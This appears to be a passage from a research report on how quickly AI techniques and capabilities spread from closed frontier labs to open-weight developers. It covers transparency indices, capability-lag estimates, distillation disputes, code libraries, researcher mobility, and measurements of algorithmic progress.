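Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Part of the fall occurred because the indicators had changed considerably, but some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

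The overall scores in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) are a poor guide to how easily outsiders can date techniques, because only one indicator requires a detailed description of the architecture. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, although anyone could inspect their open-weight models. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged about 40, although most of their scored flagship models, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, were closed.

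Disclosure about training is also limited for open-weight models. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the index's indicators, all about pretraining, to 41 open releases available by August 2026. The 27 releases that offered weights but little else met an average of 5.2 indicators. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell 11 times and rose 6 times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3. The weights still reveal the architecture, but techniques used only during training, such as a new optimizer or 8-bit arithmetic, are hard to date without a report.

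Closed developers have begun to publish more about their pace of development. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on AI's share of the company's research, its oversight of AI agents and its allocation of computing power. OpenAI published its loss curve in November. In the accompanying post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) accepted that the curve gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that labs rarely share such data. Loss curves show outsiders when a company's pretraining improved, but outsiders can't use them to date a technique unless the company also says what it changed.

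## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Outsiders can rarely see which techniques a closed model uses, but anyone with access can test it. Researchers therefore compare scores instead of methods, and measure capability lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 fall between two and ten months, and they differ mainly in what the researchers tested and how they calculated the lag.

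### One model, two lags

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka compared it with closed models on the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model at that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, 64 days before K3.1 Pro. On 3 December, 93 days after Fable 5.1's release, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model.

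Both figures are right. The public waited 64 days for a downloadable model as good as Fable 5.1, and that number won't change. On 3 December, the best open-weight model's performance level was 93 days old, and this second figure rises daily until a better open-weight model comes out. If a new best open-weight model came out every 60 days, each 64 days behind the closed model it matched, the second figure would average about 94 days.

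Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro before it published the weights, so a third figure is possible. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports trying the model on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1. This gap is a better guide to how far behind Moonshot itself was.

| Open-weight model | Release | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
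| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Ergo led the American open-weight models but not the Chinese ones, and its score of 323 only matched that of Claude Fable 5, from June.

A gap in points can change much faster than a gap in time, because one strong closed release can multiply the points gap overnight while adding only a day to the time lag. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index, three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

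### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the index's 2026 version, the original GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.

In October 2025 Epoch compared the best score of any model over time with the best open-weight score, and measured how many months the open-weight models lagged. Since January 2023 the lag had averaged 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). The gap in scores averaged 7 points. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, despite scoring one point lower. At times there was no gap. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the leading closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

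In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the overall leader by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of benchmark results, between 1 January and 28 May that year. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the latest date on which the overall leader had not been significantly better. To allow for noise, Epoch recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results and treated the open-weight model as level if it won in at least 5% of them.

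Under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model's central estimate to exceed the closed model's, the lag was six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro scored in November 2025. It had not caught up under the strict rule, but it probably had under the lenient one, since the uncertainty range around its score ran from 148 to 159.

The rise from about three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because four months lies well inside the first estimate's confidence interval and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

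### Public and private tests

Public test questions, or tasks like them, can end up in a model's training. To estimate how much this might matter, a 2026 comparison measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It defined the lag as the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open-weight model doing so, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

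Some of that difference may have other causes. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions private, and a badly configured host can lower the models' scores. Some of the "private" tests were also partly exposed to developers of closed models. Both problems would exaggerate the lag on private tests.

Results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) point the same way, and CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2, released in June, level overall with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The results differed a lot between two programming tests:

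| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

PortBench tests how well a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had placed the model's programming ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would imply a lag of two months at most. For DeepSeek-V4, CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months from nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on.

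### The skill matters too

In July 2026, Kimi K3 overtook the leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of front-end coding (building web pages and interfaces), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). In a joint British and American test of offensive cyber skills, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin but beat GLM-5.2 (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). CAISI cautions that K3's cyber estimate is less certain than those of other models because it comes from one benchmark with 41 tasks.

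Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists similar differences. On a test of professional office work, K3 was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5, so Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Mozilla also estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models could complete 50% of the time. At the rate closed models were improving, a 4.4-month lead let them handle tasks 1.74 times as long.

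In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports two tests of models' cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In the second test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

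The longer test may show that open-weight models are weaker at sustained work, but AISI treats the result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills had narrowed. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Both results may be right, since AISI tested one field and started from a different period.

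Two later results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are near the top of AISI's range. In September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones at interpreting photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. In October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch's cyber index as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Tests | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average since 2023 | 3.5 |
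| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 by the strict rule) |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Nine public tests | 4–6 |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Eight private tests | 8–10 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek-V4 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 |
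| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, K3.1 Pro | 2–3 |

In 2026, open-weight models seem to trail closed ones in general ability by roughly four to six months on public tests, and by closer to eight months on tests that developers haven't seen. Raschka's figure of two to three months applies to one unusually strong release.

### Looking back and looking ahead

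The lags in the table are measured back from an open-weight model to older closed ones. Cloutier and colleagues measured forward, from the first leading closed model of each kind to the open-weight model that matched it.

People preparing for the spread of a dangerous ability need the forward-looking number, but it can't be measured yet for the newest models. As of 3 December, no open-weight model had reached Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368 on the Progress Index. An average of completed waits leaves out such cases, so it can be too short. An average of completed adoption lags can be too short for the same reason.

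The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched on AISI's short tasks came out in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI says GLM-5.2's result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. In CAISI's exploit-writing test, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

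Closed developers also hold finished models back. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They also estimate that Fable 5 was released 114 days after Mythos finished training, assuming that training ended in mid-February. Counting from mid-February instead of Fable 5's release would raise Amazon Ergo's lag from 175 to about 289 days, although Amazon presumably also spent some time on testing.

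### Equal scores don't mean equal methods

Developers with the same techniques can get very different scores, so a short capability lag does not by itself show that open-weight developers quickly adopt the leaders' techniques. OpenAI released GPT-5 and two smaller versions on the same day in August 2025. The full model scores 150 on the ECI and the smallest, GPT-5 nano, scores 141. That difference is larger than the average gap between open-weight and closed models, even though OpenAI's engineers could use all of the company's methods on both models.

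Models with similar scores can also differ greatly in how much computation their training took. Epoch lists Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, at 148 points and 5.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, has 147 points and an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 86 times as many. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference. Better algorithms, better data or training on another model's outputs could each explain part of the difference, but the scores can't show which did.

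The main disadvantage of many open-weight developers is that they have fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Knowing a rival's method wouldn't remove that disadvantage, since the richer company can run more experiments and train larger models with the same method. Even a company that learned a new pretraining technique on the day of a rival's release would need perhaps three months for a training run.

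K3.1 Pro was able to catch up with Fable 5.1 in less time than that because Moonshot did not pretrain a new model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) explains that K3.1 Pro is a further post-trained version of July's Kimi K3. Moonshot had therefore settled the basic design before Fable 5.1 came out. The 64 days may give some indication of the speed of post-training, but they don't show how fast a new form of attention or a new optimizer moves between companies.

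### How much distillation can do

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without knowing how its maker produced them. The same Epoch article estimates that distillation can cut the computation needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen models on R1's answers, this appeared to reduce the pretraining computation needed several-fold on science questions and by far more on a mathematics test. A developer who cares about only a few benchmarks can therefore close much more of the gap than one who wants a generally capable model.

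Models distilled from R1 also do worse the smaller they are, scoring 72.6% on AIME 2024 at 32 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion and 28.9% at 1.5 billion. A developer who wants good reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

Distillation takes much less text than pretraining. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, according to Epoch, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion.

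### Accusations and replies

American companies have long complained of unauthorized distillation. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which can help others reproduce the models' abilities. The operators manipulated conversations so that the models would output this reasoning, rather than breaking into a database. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, names Moonshot as the accused company. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI attributed parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

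OpenAI first noticed this campaign in the first week of July, and Kimi K3 was out by 18 July. The campaign came too late to contribute much to K3, unless it had started earlier undetected. It could have contributed to K3.1 Pro in October, because post-training can use new data quickly.

The same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a much broader claim. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It calls distillation "the core" of their strategy and says DeepSeek used it to train V3 and R1, although DeepSeek has denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning.

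Billions of tokens would be enough to improve post-training considerably. But the amount alone can't show that distillation mattered more than the companies' own work, which includes techniques other developers have since adopted, such as latent attention.

Moonshot responded to such suspicions by saying that K3's gains came mainly from its own architecture, not from copying existing models. The commentator 佘 (2026) repeats this response in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* and argues that K3's optimizer, attention layers and experts could not have been distilled. That is true, but a company can design a new architecture and also train it on a rival's answers.

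佘 also argues that Chinese models don't depend entirely on distillation, because Moonshot still improved its model after American companies had tightened their defences. This is evidence against total dependence, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role for distillation. Moonshot could have used outputs collected earlier, or the defences could have let some through.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at cyber exploits than at some other tasks. Developers of closed models try to stop them from writing exploits, so there would be fewer such answers to copy. But a company with few chips might also have done less training for this skill, which would produce the same pattern.

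Published weights can't settle the dispute, because they don't show where the training text came from. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases, and none came with as much detail about its training data as the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

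## How techniques travel: papers, code and people

Techniques spread mainly through research papers, shared code, detailed reports on finished models, and researchers who change jobs. Distillation gives a rival some of a model's abilities, but not the techniques behind them.

### What papers leave out

A paper alone may be enough to spread a small change. RMSNorm is a one-line formula that an engineer could add to an existing program in minutes. FlashAttention's update rule is also short, but it saves time only if someone writes a fast program for a particular chip.

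*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) describes how the researcher Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without looking at the official code. He succeeded with 63.5%, where success meant that at least three-quarters of a paper's claims held up. Clear implementation details and pseudocode were the best predictor of success. When the original authors helped, the success rate was 85%.

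That difference probably overstates how much the authors' help matters, because authors with sound results may be more willing to answer questions. Raff also chose many of the papers out of personal interest, according to *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022). Still, some papers lack necessary information. Hicsonmez and colleagues blame page limits for details that appear only in the code, and add that the code sometimes differs from the paper's description. Narang's team suspected something similar when most of the transformer changes they rebuilt didn't help.

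Software can now do some of this rebuilding. Paper2Code, which uses language models to write code from a paper alone, replicated about 45% of the results on a different benchmark. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so missing code is probably a smaller obstacle now. But if a paper omits a setting, even a very good programmer has to find it by trial and error.

### Does releasing code speed up adoption?

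Zhou, Brunke and Tao (2023) found in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* that the share of papers with code at major machine learning, robotics and control conferences at least doubled between 2016 and 2021. The most-cited 1% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, consistently came with code. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, papers with code at five top conferences from 2021 to 2025 averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without it.

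Much of the citation gap between papers with and without code may arise because better-funded or more careful teams are more likely to release code. A 2023 study that compared similar papers put the advantage of releasing code at only about 20%. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), which cites that estimate, found no reliable advantage at a Brazilian conference after setting aside a few heavily cited papers. Whether the code works seems to matter more than how tidy it is. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety tests for language models, papers whose code ran without changes had significantly more citations than papers with no code. Code that needed changes brought no significant advantage, and neither did higher coding standards.

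Citation counts are only a rough guide to which techniques large models use. RMSNorm, LoRA, FlashAttention and blockwise decoding all had free code from their inventors, but their documented lags were 26, 9, 9 and 73 months respectively, so free code alone did not ensure fast adoption. It probably helped most with FlashAttention, which few teams could have written themselves.

### How one implementation reaches many users

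Most people who use a technique get it through a library, such as PEFT for LoRA, and never read the paper or its code. Hugging Face's Transformers is the largest library of model designs. Contributors submit new designs in the library's format, and maintainers review the code and merge it. Everyone who installs the next release then has the new design, including users of the many other programs that depend on Transformers.

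Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) reports that the Transformers library is installed more than three million times a day, up from 20,000 five years earlier. Many of these installations must come from automated systems that reinstall the same software, so the number of users is much lower. The library grew from 40 model architectures to over 400 in the same period. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that more than 80% of models derived from other pretrained models used the library.

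Links between libraries spread a design further. In April 2025, vLLM (2025) announced that its inference engine could run model code from Transformers, so its developers no longer had to rewrite every new design. Hugging Face also moved most attention methods into one shared interface, so different models can use the same fast kernel. The claim in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* that an improvement made once "reaches every architecture" describes the aim well but is too strong, since a faster attention kernel can't help a layer without attention.

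The documentation dates each model's release and its addition to the library. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3*, for example, gives dates 91 days apart.

| Model | Release | Added to Transformers | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLaMA* | 27 February 2023 | 16 March 2023 | 17 |
| Llama 2 (Touvron and colleagues) | 18 July 2023 | 18 July 2023 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27 December 2024 | 28 March 2025 | 91 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 24 April 2026 | 2 May 2026 | 8 |

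Llama 2 was easy to add to the library because it kept most of LLaMA's architecture. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* says that Meta and Hugging Face worked together to have support for Llama 3 ready at launch. New designs can also be added quickly. DeepSeek-V4 departs further from the standard transformer than V3 does, yet the library added it much sooner after its release (dated from DeepSeek's *Transparency*).

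### From running a model to serving customers

Code that runs a model correctly may still be too slow or unreliable for a commercial service. *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the inference engine that Alibaba uses for about 100 models and dates each step for four of them. The table counts days from each model's release.

| Model | Correct outputs | Fast enough | Ready for full traffic |
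|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 | 14 | 23 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3 | 14 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 6 | 26 | 28 |

Most of the work Alibaba's engineers did to support DeepSeek-V4 went into making it fast. They had it producing correct outputs two days before the Transformers library supported it, then spent 20 days making it fast enough. V4 mixes several kinds of attention, and its layers store several kinds of data that grow at different rates, so the engineers had to extend the inference engine's shared memory management as well as write new model code. GLM-5.2, whose attention was closer to that of earlier models, took half as long overall.

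Four models are too few to show how much an unusual design delays deployment, especially since business priorities also affected the dates. Other dates of "support" may refer to a much earlier step. On the day of MiniMax-M3's release, vLLM announced that its engine could serve the model, 24 days before Alibaba considered the model ready for full traffic.

Alibaba also changed its own software because of how other companies share models. From June 2024 its engineers wrote model code in C++, a programming language that runs fast but is laborious to write. Most new models arrived as Python code for PyTorch and Hugging Face's tools, so the engineers had to translate each one. In June 2025 they moved the model-specific code to Python and kept C++ for shared jobs such as scheduling and managing memory.

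### When fast code holds back new designs

Libraries and fast kernels also make it harder for a new design to compete. Specialists have tuned the code for standard attention for years, while an alternative usually starts with code from one research group. If a new form of attention needed 30% fewer operations but its code reached only 30% of the chip's peak speed, compared with 70% for the standard version, it would take about 1.6 times as long to run. A team might reject it for being slow, even though better code would make it faster than the standard design.

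In small tests, AdamW beat Muon at equal training time, partly because Muon's code was unoptimized. Moonshot had the resources to write better software. Smaller teams often have to use existing code, and many start from the same few projects. Hicsonmez and colleagues studied which earlier repositories researchers acknowledged in their own code and found that the top 20% received 81.5% of the acknowledgements. Teams that build on a popular repository inherit its choices of normalization, activation and attention.

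This can help explain why RMSNorm, RoPE and SwiGLU became so common after LLaMA, but it didn't stop developers from changing attention. In Tan and colleagues' inventory, 22 of 27 releases from 2026 no longer use full attention in every layer. At a million tokens, the savings are large enough to justify writing new kernels. That work would be harder to justify for a change that improves a model by 1%. Hugging Face has made alternatives somewhat easier to try by letting users register their own attention function without editing the model's code.

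### Reports on finished models

Techniques that work well separately can interfere with each other. For instance, Zoph and colleagues found that gated activations made sparse models less stable. Someone planning an expensive training run therefore needs to know which combinations work at full size, but papers on a single technique rarely cover that.

Detailed technical reports fill this gap. Meta's July 2024 report on Llama 3 covered a 405-billion-parameter model from its architecture to its post-training. DeepSeek's V3 report that December described a model that combined latent attention, mixture-of-experts, a new way of balancing the experts, multi-token prediction and 8-bit training. DeepSeek had already tested latent attention and mixture-of-experts together in V2.

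The history of latent attention suggests that evidence from a full-size model matters to adoption. Kimi K2 used latent attention and most of the DeepSeek-V3 design. When Moonshot released K2, latent attention had been public for 14 months, but the V3 report was only seven months old. Training K2 would have taken months in any case, so the report may have affected Moonshot's design choices more than its timing.

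A team that copies a whole design also copies parts that its inventors may soon replace. *DeepSeek-V4* kept V3's expert framework and multi-token prediction but replaced its latent attention with a new hybrid design. Reports could save other teams time by describing failures, as DeepSeek did for R1. Most reports cover failures only briefly, so the people who ran the experiments are often the only source of this information.

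### Researchers who change employers

California courts refuse to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements, so a researcher in San Francisco can usually join a rival immediately. Non-competes can be valid in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Fortune (2025) mentions strict non-competes among the methods AI companies use to keep staff. Even a six-month ban would matter because a technique like Muon can reach a large model in nine months.

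Many employees move between the leading laboratories. A report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, cited in Fortune, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. OpenAI had kept 67% of the employees it hired over the previous two years.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from the data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind still hired about two people for each one it lost, down from 12 in 2023. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the modern mixture-of-experts layer, multi-query attention and SwiGLU, left Google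 for OpenAI.

These figures count people, and outsiders cannot measure what knowledge those people brought. Trade-secret law forbids taking code or confidential documents to a new employer, but it is much harder to stop someone from remembering that an approach failed or recognizing early signs that a training run is going wrong.

RLHF moved to a new company with some of its authors. The 2017 paper had six authors, including Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who worked on it at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic described its own RLHF assistant in 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper. It could have used the basic method without them, since that had been public for years, but their experience with unreliable labels and unstable training probably helped the new company keep pace with OpenAI and DeepMind.

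A lab can build competitive models without hiring from the leaders, though. Fortune (2026) points out that DeepSeek and Moonshot did so without competing for the same pool of researchers. They had papers, code and their own experienced staff, and may also have distilled rivals' outputs.

### Has secrecy lengthened the lags?

Leading laboratories have published less about their methods since 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research in order to protect its lead (via The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said (via Slashdot, *DeepMind is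 Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

Code has become scarcer too. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied. They say this may be partly because some companies want to slow down competitors and some authors run out of time to tidy their code.

An embargo makes rivals wait longer for a technique, but the usual measure of lag leaves out the extra wait because it starts at publication. Suppose a company discovers a technique in January, uses it in March and publishes it in September, and a rival adopts it the following May. The rival's lag is eight months from publication but 16 months from discovery. The company's own lag from publication is minus six months. A six-month embargo would have added little to the time mixture-of-experts took to reach frontier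 systems, but six months is longer than Muon took to reach Moonlight.

Secrecy doesn't always gain much time, because several groups may have the same idea. In October 2019, three groups published very similar simplifications of layer normalization, so keeping one version secret would have achieved little.

So far, rivals don't seem to have fallen further behind overall. DeepSeek-R1 followed o1 much sooner than anyone matched GPT-3, even though OpenAI hid o1's training method and had described GPT-3's openly. But R1 could start from an existing base model. In early 2026 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, put the gap between closed and open-weight models at three to six months and thought it was shrinking. He said in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* that much progress now comes from post-training and longer reasoning, which rivals can match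 without pretraining a new model. So secrecy could be slowing the spread of pretraining techniques even while rivals catch up faster on test scores.

Restrictions on publishing may also encourage researchers to leave. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's worsening staff losses coincided with its stricter publishing rules. Current and former staff also cited rivals' pay and stock, low morale and frustration with Google's position, so the rules may have been a minor reason. But a researcher who leaves because of them can use unpublished knowledge at a rival before the embargo on the paper ends.

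## Engineering increments or conceptual insights

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the field is "constantly coming up with ideas, large and small" that make AI models more efficient. He said every leading company regularly finds ways to reduce computation, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. He guessed that these savings together made models about four times more efficient each year. If so, short adoption lags are to be expected, because a field with so much money and so many chips and researchers can find, test and use ideas faster than before.

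Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes this guess and doesn't believe it. He thinks even a generous reading of it implies a factor of at least 3,000 over seven years. He credits changes to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer itself and one corrected mistake about model size, with a factor of about 10 at most since 2018, or 30% a year. On this view, most techniques with short lags were refinements of a design that already worked, and their lags are weak evidence of how long another idea as big as the transformer would take.

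Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys more chips, and communication between them lowers this to 40%. If its engineers get it back to 60%, they have made training 1.5 times as efficient. But anyone who has already counted the full computing power of the extra chips shouldn't count this gain as well.

Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a recent project that matches GPT-2's scores for $73 of computing. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, optimizations such as faster GPU code for 2.5, and better training text for 8. He picked these numbers to show that his view can explain the total, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

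Byrnes says he has never trained a language model and wrote the post quickly. A critical reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists techniques in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 that his main source had not tested. These include small experts, latent attention, multi-token prediction and Muon with QK-Clip. After comments on his first version, Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5× to 10×.

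Byrnes sees this as part of an older debate. One school holds that people working on a machine learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other holds that many improvements remain, which together are worth orders of magnitude but take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes leans toward the first view. He thinks refinements mature fast but add little in total, so he doesn't fit neatly on either side of the argument about lags.

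### Rates that depend on what one measures

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known measurement. It used more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved about every 8 months. The 90% confidence interval is 2 to 22 months, equivalent to dividing the computation needed by between 64 and about 1.5 each year.

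Later estimates are higher, partly because they cover more than pretraining methods. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* compares models' overall abilities with their training computation and finds that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, follows the most efficiently trained models from 2023 to 2025. Its estimate includes post-training, which can raise scores greatly with little extra computation.

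In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which techniques produced the progress Ho's team had measured.

| Source | Period | Yearly fall in training computation for equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2018–2026 | 1.3 times, core algorithm only |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
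| Amodei's guess | 2025 | 4 times |
| Epoch AI | Recent frontier models | 6 times |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16–60 times |

### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach's team started with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with the usual modern parts. They replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how many times more computation the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. This ratio is the newer part's compute-equivalent gain.

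| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Post-norm to pre-norm | 1.87 |
| Plain gradient steps to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Sine and cosine positions to RoPE | 1.44 |
| Ungated activation to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm, both pre-norm | 1.09 |
| Different step-size schedules | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying these separately measured gains exaggerates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once (the activation, normalization, position encoding and step-size schedule), the older model needed only 1.33 times as much computation, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.55. Another way of reading the training curves gives 2.7, which is still lower. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would overstate the new engine's advantage.

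Together, the tested changes, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, gave a factor of 7.9. Multiplying this by rough estimates from other papers of 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better text and 1.6 for better tokens gives a total of about 76, compared with the 22,000 that Ho's team had found.

### Gains that grow with computation

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. They trained the modern transformer, the version with four parts reversed, and an LSTM, each at many sizes. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce the loss to zero, and they put the minimum at 1.9. Each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss above that minimum by about 19% for both transformers, but only 14% for the LSTM.

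The LSTM falls further behind as computation increases. It needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The two transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so RoPE, SwiGLU and the new forms of normalization seem to give about the same modest saving at any size.

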